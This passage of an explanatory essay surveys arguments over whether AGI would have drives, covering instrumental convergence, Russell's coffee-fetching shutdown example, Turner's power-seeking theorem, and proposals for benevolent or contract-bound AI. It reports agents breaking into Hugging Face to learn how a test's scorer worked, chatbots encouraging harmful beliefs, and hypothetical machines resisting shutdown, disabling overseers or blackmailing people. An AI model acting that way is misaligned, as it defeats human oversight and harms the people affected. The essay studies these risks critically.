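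Hawkins's defenders can accept that planning needs a reward signal. A reply in the Numenta forum thread *My "Thousand Brains" book review* says the brain's decision-making machinery takes reward and punishment signals as inputs, and calls these "the actual sources of motivation". If so, designers could choose the signals and include none for rank or survival. Drexler argues that training rewards change a model's parameters and are not something the model collects, so a system that has learned to win a game need not want to play it.

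This is a good answer to the claim that every planner must have a permanent will of its own, but a weaker reason to think the signals would be the right ones. A planner that ranks its options by a bad standard can do harm while the plan lasts, even if it has no goals afterward.

### Krier's dispute with AI Futures

Séb Krier of Google doesn't deny that superintelligence is possible, but he doubts that it must arrive "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". He was replying to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, a course the project's staff recommend. One of his nine objections was that the plan assumes what he calls the "Sand God" view of AI, in which AI has drives and is misaligned by nature.

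AI Futures answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that researchers at the leading AI companies routinely talk about the motivations of AI systems because it is "useful and predictive". AI Futures calls this taking the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. It also pointed out that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this last point misreads Krier. Boudry takes "unitary" to mean that each system has goals coherent enough to make it a single agent, however many systems there are.

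The argument for attributing drives to a machine because doing so predicts its behavior has some force. If a machine keeps restarting itself, learning that it doesn't really want to continue is little help to someone trying to shut it down. But such predictions can work in a narrow range of situations and fail outside it. Assuming that a chess program wants to protect its king helps a player predict its moves, but the player would be wrong to infer that the program wants to stay open after the game.

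The reply counts against Krier only if attributing drives to a system helps people predict what it does across many situations. If an AI pursued one aim in very different tasks, even when users asked for something else, it would be best described as an agent with a drive. If its apparent aims changed with every prompt, Krier's description would be better. Experiments can test which description fits.

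### Agents that work without new prompts

Kaplan's picture of a machine waiting for input suits a chatbot better than an agent. A reader's comment under Boudry's essay makes this objection, noting that agents already pursue goals and that the length of task they can complete keeps doubling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) measures this length by how long the task would take a skilled person. The length at which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time was at least 16 hours.

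An instruction may also have no natural end. The AGI in the dam example will always have more electricity to produce, so it might never need to wait for another input.

Defenders of the view can reply that the goal still comes from a person, and that working for a long time is different from wanting to survive. Developers can also give each agent a deadline, a budget and a limited range of permitted actions, as Drexler recommends. These precautions are sensible but have to hold against a capable system that is trying hard to complete its task. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined in, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked.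 That apparent motive came from the test and required no will to dominate.

### Harm without malice

Pinker considers a case much like the dam example, in which an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that a machine able to rewire brains couldn't understand what people meant. He considers the ability to balance conflicting goals and interpret a speaker's intentions part of intelligence.

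A capable AGI would probably understand that the engineers didn't want the town flooded. But Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something weakens his argument, because an AGI could know what the engineers meant without wanting to do it. Similarly, one of Yoshida and Man's simulated agents could detect that its partner was short of energy but still rarely passed it food.

Pinker's argument from testing doesn't have this problem. Engineers develop technology step by step and adjust it when something goes wrong, and he reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. Engineers achieved this partly by studying past accidents, which works only if people survive with enough control to correct the design. He also expected that an AI without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a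 vat". Companies now routinely provide this cooperation by giving agents software tools and internet access.

Others who hold this view say that an AI without drives could still be dangerous. Drexler worries most about systems that people select because they find them pleasing. He cites social media algorithms, which developers optimised to hold people's attention. In his account, these algorithms produced addiction and polarisation without pursuing any goals of their own. A more capable system could give people what they appear to want while weakening their judgement, and its users might have little reason to complain until the damage was done.

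Heylighen warns that an obedient AI could do harm for criminals, who could use it to find weaknesses in computer systems, and also for well-meaning users. An assistant trying to save its user's job might look for compromising information about the boss and use it for blackmail. The assistant would gain nothing, and the user might never have thought of blackmail. Heylighen expects training to prevent obvious abuses like this one, but admits that people can sometimes get round the safeguards. For a similar reason, Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. He compares them to a virus, which may not "want" to kill anyone but can still do enormous damage.

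## The case that AGI would be benevolent

An AGI with no drives of its own would at best be obedient. Some people expect more and think an AGI in charge of a dam would care what happened to the farmers downstream, but they disagree about why. It might work out that it ought to care, pick up the concern from human writing, find that it benefits from good relations with people, or care because its makers designed it to.

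### Moral insight

Many people think moral progress comes partly from better reasoning. Opponents of slavery, for example, pointed out that slave owners had no good reason to deny others the rights they claimed for themselves. A mind that reasoned far better than ours might discover further moral truths and act on them. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suggest that people often assume a more intelligent AI would be more moral.

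In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung examines an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent AGI would know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent AGI would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

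Philosophers call the first premise moral realism and the third motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. Externalists accept that most people who think stealing is wrong are reluctant to steal, but think someone could hold that belief and feel no reluctance.

Both premises have many supporters. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. The argument needs both realism and internalism, and the share who hold both could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent. It would be 27 per cent if the two opinions were independent, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the share is probably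 lower than that.

The dispute over the third premise goes back to the eighteenth century. David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. On his view, an AGI could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on them. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational agent would act morally, because making an exception of itself would be irrational. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, Good's intelligence explosion would produce machines that were morally better than people as well as cleverer.

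A Humean can accept that some rational agents would converge on the same values and still doubt that an AGI would be one of them. A contributor to Oxford University Press's blog (2015) notes that superintelligence might grow out of programs for trading shares, fighting wars or comforting lonely people, and finds it absurd to expect them all to want the same things. Such a machine might also be extremely good at getting what it wants without having conscious plans or values for reason to correct. A Kantian could reply that this machine isn't fully rational. But if being rational includes being moral, an AGI's skill at solving problems isn't enough to show that it will be rational.

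If the Kantian view is right and a system's values depend on its reasoning, a more intelligent system may reject the values its makers gave it. Its makers could not be sure that it would reject only the bad ones.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect anyone from a dangerous AGI. He considers the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements, because on the internalist view they use moral words without fully meaning them. Similarly, if an AGI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

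A defender might do better to appeal to how minds learn. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. In support, he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to build a very capable AGI without moral sensitivity, even though such a machine is logically possible.

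Dung replies that sensitivity to moral considerations is an ability, and an AGI could have it without any wish to use it. He points out that reinforcement learning can make systems very good at pursuing almost any reward, including pointless ones such as the score in a video game. He leaves open whether this holds for the much wider abilities an AGI would need. Psychopaths are also an uncertain guide, because their deficits occur in brains that normally use emotion to learn.

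Human history offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Dung, summarizing his paper for *New Work in Philosophy*, mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But the Nazis had driven many of the best scientists out of Germany for being Jewish, and two who stayed, the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were committed Nazis. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the counterexample of Ted Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician whose bombs killed three people.

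A few cases can't settle whether intelligence and goodness tend to go together, and even a strong link among people might not extend to machines. Almost everyone inherits some capacity for sympathy and guilt and some wish to be well thought of. Intelligence may help people apply these feelings more widely, for example to foreigners or animals, but it may not be able to create them. A. Nobody similarly regards morality as an adaptation to life in groups, and concludes that an AGI will lack it unless someone programs it in. That conclusion goes too far, because morality, like a survival drive, might have sources other than evolution and deliberate design.

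People also seem to change their deepest aims after reflection, and an AGI might do the same. Dung replies that a proposed change has to be justified by the aims the AGI already has. A machine that wanted only to generate electricity would have no reason to start caring about farmers, because caring about them would mean less electricity. He compares such an aim to hunger, which people don't lose by reflecting. Hunger strikers do overrule their hunger for a cause, but they have other concerns to weigh against it, which a machine with a single aim would lack.

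### Values absorbed from human writing

Heylighen thinks LLMs already have something like human values. He argues that most authors write things their readers find morally acceptable, so an LLM that has learned to predict their writing will tend to write such things too. This argument doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist.

Heylighen gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is ___". An LLM is likely to continue with "evil" or "morally wrong and unjust", and practically certain not to continue with "a type of motor sport", because hardly anyone would write that. He concludes that LLMs "by default give ethical answers".

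Heylighen extends the argument from sentences to plans. Suppose someone asks a very capable LLM to design a factory that makes as many paperclips as possible, and the LLM has learned a way to turn living tissue into paperclips. Heylighen says it would never suggest using people as raw material, because each step of its plan has to be plausible given everything it was trained on. He thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to LLMs because they learn facts and values together from the same text.

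He also reports that LLMs' moral reasoning seems to improve along with their general reasoning. Some recent chatbots appear to have reached the highest of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, at which people reason from universal principles instead of from convention or fear of punishment. But Kohlberg assessed the reasons people gave for their answers to moral dilemmas, so a chatbot that does well by his standard can argue like a principled person, which Dung's amoralist could also do.

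One problem with Heylighen's argument is that human writing records a great deal of cruelty and ambition. Crime novels, war memoirs and trial transcripts are full of the plans for murder or theft that he considers very unlikely to appear in the texts. Probability also depends on context. If the unfinished sentence appeared in the diary of a fictional war criminal, a defence of the killing would be a likely ending. A model that could never write such an ending would be worse at predicting text. Decent answers are therefore the default mainly when the surrounding text makes them likely.

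A low probability of harm also matters more when an agent acts many times. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 steps is about 63 per cent. A company running thousands of copies of the agent would reach that number quickly.

A second problem is that predicting a norm differs from living by it. A historian can predict which insults would have led to a duel in 1800 without wanting to fight anyone. An LLM could likewise predict what a good person would do while its own choices depended on something else.

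Heylighen's defenders have a good reply to this, at least for simple agents. When software carries out whatever an LLM writes, the model's prediction is also its action, whereas the historian can make a prediction and then do something else. If the model writes the command that a conscientious assistant would write, the software executes it, and no separate motive is needed.

The reply is weaker for models that have gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, which can reward things that no decent author would have written. Such a model may still describe moral norms perfectly while its choices have moved away from them, and finding out how often this happens would take experiments. Heylighen himself wants developers to add training in moral principles. His argument helps explain why chatbots behave decently in ordinary conversation. But by his own account, LLMs have learned enough for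 most common situations that people have written about, whereas an AGI running a continent's power grid would often face choices that nobody had described.

### Peace as the better bargain

An AGI might treat people well without sharing any of their values. Some people expect this because powerful animals often live peacefully beside weaker ones. In the Ethiopian highlands, for example, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but farmers need them for pollination and beekeepers look after them. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and most people never think about plankton. A fight to the death is only one possible outcome when creatures have different aims, and it is fairly rare in nature.

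People who make this argument add that greater power doesn't by itself make a massacre more likely. An AGI that could easily destroy humans could also easily avoid them or find new ways to cooperate with them. It could also talk to them. The AI researcher Katja Grace has suggested that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that the two can't communicate. Ants could do useful work in small spaces if people could explain the job and give them sugar in return.

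The examples leave out species that did badly. Steller's sea cow was a large, harmless relative of the manatee. European explorers first described it in 1741, and hunters had killed the last of them within about thirty years. People have destroyed many more species through indifference than through hatred, by clearing the forests where they lived. Plankton are relatively safe from human indifference because people rarely want to use the ocean in ways that exclude them. An AGI that wanted land, water and electricity would compete for things that people need.

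In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people could use law to give both humans and AGIs a reason to keep the peace. They consider an AGI whose aims conflict with human ones. It has a reason to attack first because people might switch it off at any time. People know this, so they have a reason to switch it off. Each side attacks even though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. The two sides could then trade, and whichever attacked would lose the gains from future trade.

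Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) also proposes a contract between people and AI. She thinks AI systems may discover the same moral values as people, but doubts that they would hold on to those values if people used them to keep AI subordinate. A mutually beneficial contract would give AI systems a rational reason to cooperate even without shared values. Both proposals assume that an AGI wants something a contract could give it. If Drexler and Heylighen are right that AI systems need not want anything for themselves, an AGI might have no interest in a contract, but then it would also have no selfish reason to attack.

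Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. If an AGI is a thousand times better than people at engineering but only ten times better at nursing, it gains by concentrating on engineering and paying people to nurse. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, guarantees that people will have something to sell, but not that they can live on what they earn. When tractors and cars spread, horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work no longer paid for their feed, and owners bred far fewer of them.

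Comparative advantage also assumes that neither side can take what it wants by force. Suppose trade with people is worth 3 units a year to an AGI. The land and energy people use would be worth 5 units a year to it, but it would lose 30 units fighting a war to get them. Over ten years, trade brings in 30 units and war a net 20, so peace is better. Over twenty years, trade brings in 60 and war 70. War becomes the better choice after fifteen years, or after seven and a half if trade is worth only 1 unit a year. Peace is better over any length of time only if trade is worth at least as much per year as the resources people use.

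In Trivers's model of reciprocity, patience favours cooperation because a cheat gains once and then loses a partner, but it favours war when the winner keeps the land for good. An AGI that could maintain itself for centuries might be very patient.

Peace could still last if war remained too risky, or if the AGI had other reasons to respect property. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about whether machines share their values and more about whether the machines obey the law. If many AGIs relied on property rights in dealing with one another, each might hesitate to rob humans, because the others could take the theft as a sign that their own property was unsafe. This would help, but the AGIs might agree among themselves that the rules didn't cover humans. European colonists protected one another's property for centuries while taking land from the people who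 already lived there.

Even if the bargain held, it would produce restraint rather than benevolence. An AGI with a good trade agreement would leave the farms their water for as long as it benefited from doing so. That may be enough for people who only want to survive, and an advantage is that nobody would need to know how to make a machine care about humans.

### Care built in on purpose

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks people will have to make machines care about them. In August 2025 he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He doubted that people could keep machines much more intelligent than themselves submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. The baby gets what it needs because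 evolution made its crying hard for its mother to ignore.

Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct, but he answered the worry that an AGI might remove it by saying that most mothers wouldn't want to stop caring about their children, because then the children might die. Dung's reason for doubting that a machine could reason its way into caring about people supports Hinton. If an AGI judges every change by its present aims, one that already cares about people has a reason to go on caring. The difficulty is giving the machine the right kind of care to begin with.

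By Hamilton's rule, a mother's care spreads because her children share her genes. People and an AGI would not share genes, so evolution can't simply produce the same care in an AGI. But once the instinct to care exists, it can extend beyond relatives, because it responds to signals that other animals can also give. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, and people spend a lot of money on their dogs. In his reply to Hinton, LeCun suggested that human fondness for helpless animals is probably a side effect of parental instincts. He said he had long proposed something similar to Hinton's idea, in which designers would build empathy and submission to humans into AI as fixed objectives that work much as instincts do in animals.

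Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents show on a very small scale that such a design can work, but in their simulations the partner's need was already a number, and nobody has a number for how well a person's life is going. Care that depends on signals can also go to the wrong target. A warbler's instinct to care for its young is strong and sincere, but it can lead the bird to raise a cuckoo's chick.

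Mothers are less obedient to their children than Hinton's comparison suggests. Trivers showed in 1974 that a mother and her child have partly conflicting interests. Suppose another month of nursing would give a child 1 extra descendant but leave its future full siblings with 1.5 fewer. The mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours a mother who stops. The child shares only half its genes with a sibling, so the siblings' loss counts for only 0.75 against its own gain of 1, and selection favours a child that keeps demanding milk. When food is short, some mammals abandon or eat their young. An AGI looking after eight billion people would have to settle far more conflicts among them than any mother does among her children, and maternal instinct would be little help in settling them fairly.

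The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an old friend of Hinton's, disagreed with him at the same conference. She called maternal instinct the wrong way to frame the problem, and wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their power to run their own lives. Her objection applies even if Hinton's plan succeeds. A loving mother decides when her toddler sleeps and what he eats, and an AGI that regarded adults as toddlers might make such decisions for them. A defender of Hinton could answer that good mothers also want their children to grow up and leave home, but a child eventually becomes as capable as his mother, whereas people might never catch up with an AGI. Its makers would have to make it value people's independence for its own sake, which would sometimes conflict with keeping people safe.

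Li's answer is also incomplete. Preserving human control is a good aim while people still have it, but Hinton was asking what might protect people after machines had become too intelligent to control. In those circumstances, a machine would need some motive to respect human dignity.

### When the aim is kind

Even if developers managed to give an AGI a benevolent aim, it might do terrible harm because they had described the aim badly or because it took the aim more seriously than people do.

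The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) that developers should give superintelligent machines the aim of making people happy. The machines would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and gestures. As Heylighen recounts the dispute, Yudkowsky asked how the AI would know it was succeeding. If it counted smiling faces, the most efficient way to raise the count would be to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces built from molecules, which might leave no people to be happy.

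Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and so wouldn't mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. Yudkowsky thought this missed the problem. Developers would have trained the machine on examples, perhaps photographs of smiling and frowning people, and many rules could fit all of them, such as "a happy person" or "a certain curved shape". The examples might not distinguish the two, because nobody would think to include a photograph of a molecular smiley. A more intelligent machine would be better at following whichever rule it had learned.

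In 2014, the computer scientist Richard Loosemore objected to a similar story, in which an AI makes everyone happy by forcibly giving them drugs that act on the brain's reward system. The AI knows that people are screaming at it to stop and that its designers never wanted this, yet it treats its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore argued that a machine able to ignore so much contrary evidence would make similar mistakes about everything else, and so would be too irrational to become superintelligent, let alone overcome human resistance.

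Loosemore is right if the machine is trying to find out what people mean by happiness, because then their screams are evidence that its answer is wrong. If its aim is only to increase a measured quantity, the screams are evidence only that people object. It can have accurate beliefs about their objections and still carry on, as in Pinker's example of the flooded town.

LLMs have weakened Yudkowsky's example, because they have learned from human writing that a molecular smiley isn't a happy person. But developers still have to choose what to reward, and they often reward users' approval. Heylighen reports that some people with unhealthy beliefs have become psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them to take those beliefs further. The chatbots had learned to please people, which is close to making them happy but can have very different results.

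A benevolent aim could also have unwelcome results even if it were described correctly. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that respects human interests and surpasses people in both moral reasoning and science. (Anti-natalism is the view that it is bad to bring new people into existence.) At first it wants to increase happiness. Then it discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, and that their lives almost never contain enough joy to make up for it. It also notices that people find it more urgent to relieve suffering than to make contented people happier, and infers that they care most about reducing suffering. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that never being born would be best for future people.

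The machine can also explain why people would reject this conclusion. Natural selection has given them what Metzinger calls "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to stay alive and prevents them from judging fairly whether life is worth living. The machine never evolved and doesn't have this bias. Metzinger notes that it would be equally willing to end its own existence if it saw good reason to. Zador and LeCun find it reassuring that an AI would lack a survival instinct, but in Metzinger's story that lack lets the machine calmly recommend the end of humanity.

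Metzinger says he isn't making a prediction. Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. Metzinger also considers a happier version in which the AI changes human brains so that life becomes worth living. He admits that his claim about the amount of suffering might be false, and Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* calls the assumption that suffering outweighs happiness the hardest to prove. Many people who have suffered a great deal say they are glad to be alive. Metzinger's machine would attribute this to existence bias, but if it discounts every report that life is good, it needs another way to judge how much the good parts are worth.

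Metzinger denies that there are moral truths, so his AI is only trying to make people's own values consistent. For a moral realist, the outcome could be even more disturbing, because the machine might be right. Dung accepts that a perfectly moral superintelligence could cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and says people probably ought not to resist in that case.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor argues that the AI's conclusion depends on what its designers meant by ethics. If they told it to infer people's values from their choices, it would never conclude that their wish to live was a bias, because almost everyone chooses to go on living. If they told it to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it might reach that conclusion, but there are many ways to make someone's conflicting wishes consistent.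 Gloor adds that counting only pleasure and suffering leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

Metzinger thinks the designers would have to decide beforehand whether to let the machine recommend that humanity should end. Ruling this out would exempt their own view of life from the examination they had built the machine to carry out, but allowing it might give them an adviser that almost everyone would want to switch off. He expects that people would immediately go to war with it.

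## The case that almost any goal makes AGI dangerous

Many people who fear AGI agree with Pinker and LeCun that a designed machine needn't have an animal's desire for survival or status. But they point out that it would have some goal, and that staying in operation and gaining resources help with nearly every goal. A person who dislikes driving may still learn to drive to get to work, and a machine with no interest in power for its own sake might likewise seek it to achieve its goal.

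### Any intelligence, any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom built this argument from two claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, might in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever.

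He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain normally, except that he doesn't mind pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, for example at getting all his dental appointments moved to Tuesdays. The thesis concerns only this kind of skill, so it could be true even if moral truths exist and would motivate any fully rational mind.

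The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom doesn't claim that every combination is equally likely, or that engineers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they chose. He also allows exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

He also guesses that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That was more plausible in 2012, before the most capable systems learned from human writing. The thesis doesn't depend on this guess. It is an answer to people who think great intelligence guarantees good values, and it could be true even if every AGI people build turns out to be kind.

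### Goals that serve other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for people's safety. He expected advanced systems to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives, by which he meant that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to fill in their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

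Bostrom's own version is the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

1. Self-preservation. An agent with a goal for next year is more likely to achieve it if the agent is still running next year.
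2. Keeping its final goals. An agent that wants paperclips should expect fewer of them if someone changes it to want staples.
3. Better thinking. An agent that reasons well chooses better means to its ends.
4. Better technology. Efficient methods produce more of whatever the agent wants from the same materials.
5. Resources. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for most projects.

He qualifies nearly all of them. An agent with access to reliable experts may not bother to make itself smarter. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the same goal. An agent might even deliberately change its final goals, for example to value keeping promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

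Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis implies that such a machine could be superintelligent. The convergence thesis implies that it would often have a reason to gather unlimited material and to remove anyone who might switch it off or change its goal. Human bodies also contain atoms it could use. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) credits a similar story to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In his version, a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

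Giving the machine a modest goal may not make it safe. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it checks again, then gathers more resources to keep checking. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine loses nothing by using resources and has no better use for them, even a tiny gain justifies another check. Designers could prevent this by penalizing the machine for using resources or by letting it stop once it is sure enough.

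The same reasoning can also favour good behaviour. Bostrom accepts that people might arrange things, for example through a trade agreement, so that the machine gets the most paperclips by helping them. But its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to get more paperclips by destroying humanity.

### Fetching the coffee

In September 2019, LeCun shared on Facebook the Scientific American article he had written with Zador, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in the comments. Russell, who often points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, described a toy problem in which a machine gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching it off first, and the machine has a button that disables the person. The best solution always includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given this machine any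 hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the machine and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch the machine off. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the machine presses it. If the designers subtract a penalty of more than 0.01 for pressing the button, the machine does better by leaving the person alone.

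LeCun replied that designers would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguards of this kind, just as car makers would be stupid to leave out brakes. He also said the machine would stop trying to survive once it had delivered the coffee. If it misbehaved, he said, people could update its objective, and a second machine built only to stop it would win. He thought instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would seek dominance too.

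Zador doubted that attacking people was a good solution. A robot of limited power would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

Russell's example shows that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without a built-in drive to survive. It doesn't show that real designers would leave out the penalty. But Zador's force field shows how hard the penalty might be to write, because a penalty for harming people wouldn't cover the force field. Designers would have to think of every way a machine might keep itself running, or find one rule that covered them all. LeCun's plan to update the objective has a similar problem, because a capable machine would have a reason to prevent any update that changed its goal. Orangutans may show only that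 animals with limited foresight don't act on every reason they have.

Russell and LeCun also drew opposite lessons from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a target. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a bad side effect and correcting it. Both descriptions are accurate, but Facebook's algorithms could not resist correction. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not, because humanity's survival was at stake.

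### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues tried to formalize this dispute. They model the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives that state's reward. An optimal agent chooses the actions that maximize its total reward, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, and γ is between 0 and 1. Switching the agent off puts it in a state it can never leave.

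They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, where each goal is an assignment of rewards to states. For a state *s*,

power = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of (*V* − *R*)

*V* is the most reward an agent starting in *s* can obtain. The formula subtracts *R*, the reward for *s* itself, because the agent has no control over its starting state. The fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A state with no exit then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

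These averages depend on which goals someone considers likely. To avoid choosing, Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. They define most goals as favouring one action over another if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. They prove that this holds when the first action leaves the agent with a copy of the second action's options, and possibly more. They also prove that most goals give an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run no reason to end up in any one particular final state. A switched-off agent is stuck in one such state, so for these agents most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

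"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as one example. A player who goes left runs into a ghost and stays dead, while one who goes right can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns of play. Most ways of scoring the game therefore favour going right, even if the score has nothing to do with the original rules.

Keeping options open can be harmless or even desirable. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because the damage could never be undone. Gaining power can also waste time. In another of their examples, one route keeps three destinations within reach, while the other leads more directly to two of them. With random rewards, the first route gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but the second is better for two thirds of goals.

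### A small example with four outcomes

Suppose that switching off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose any of three others. If the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one requires staying on is 3/4. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99/100.

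Shuffling the values among the outcomes gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. The agent does best by switching off in 6 of them and by staying on in the other 18.

Training doesn't hand out values at random, and developers can use it to favour switching off when someone asks. Suppose all the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training then adds a bonus *b*, also between 0 and 1, to the value of switching off. The probability that staying on is still best becomes

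3/4 − *b* + *b*⁴/4

Training could also have the opposite effect, because rewarding a system for finishing tasks may lower the value of switching off halfway through one.

| Change to the value of switching off | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 98% |
| none | 75% |
| +0.25 | 50% |
| +0.5 | 27% |
| +0.75 | 8% |
| +1 | 0% |

The bonus has to be reliable as well as large. If training gave a bonus of 1 to 99 systems in every 100 and none to the other, staying on would still be best for about 0.75 per cent of systems.

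The result also depends on the outcomes' values being independent. If the three outcomes that can be reached by staying on always had the same value, they would count as a single outcome, and the probability would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses this dependence as an objection. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large sealed-off region in which the machine can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contained nine of the twelve possible outcomes, the best outcome would be there with probability 3/4, and most goals would favour going in. Designers could then make machines safe merely by telling them about Dreamland. A clever machine would presumably notice that Dreamland's outcomes are much the same. But then, Thorstad argues, we can infer little from the number of outcomes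 about whether it would avoid shutdown either.

A defender of the theorem can reply that the outcomes of staying on do differ for most goals anyone would give a machine. An AGI whose goal was electricity could get very different amounts depending on how it ran the dams, and it would get none in Dreamland. This is a good reply, but it relies on knowing something about the machine's goal, and counting shuffles was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

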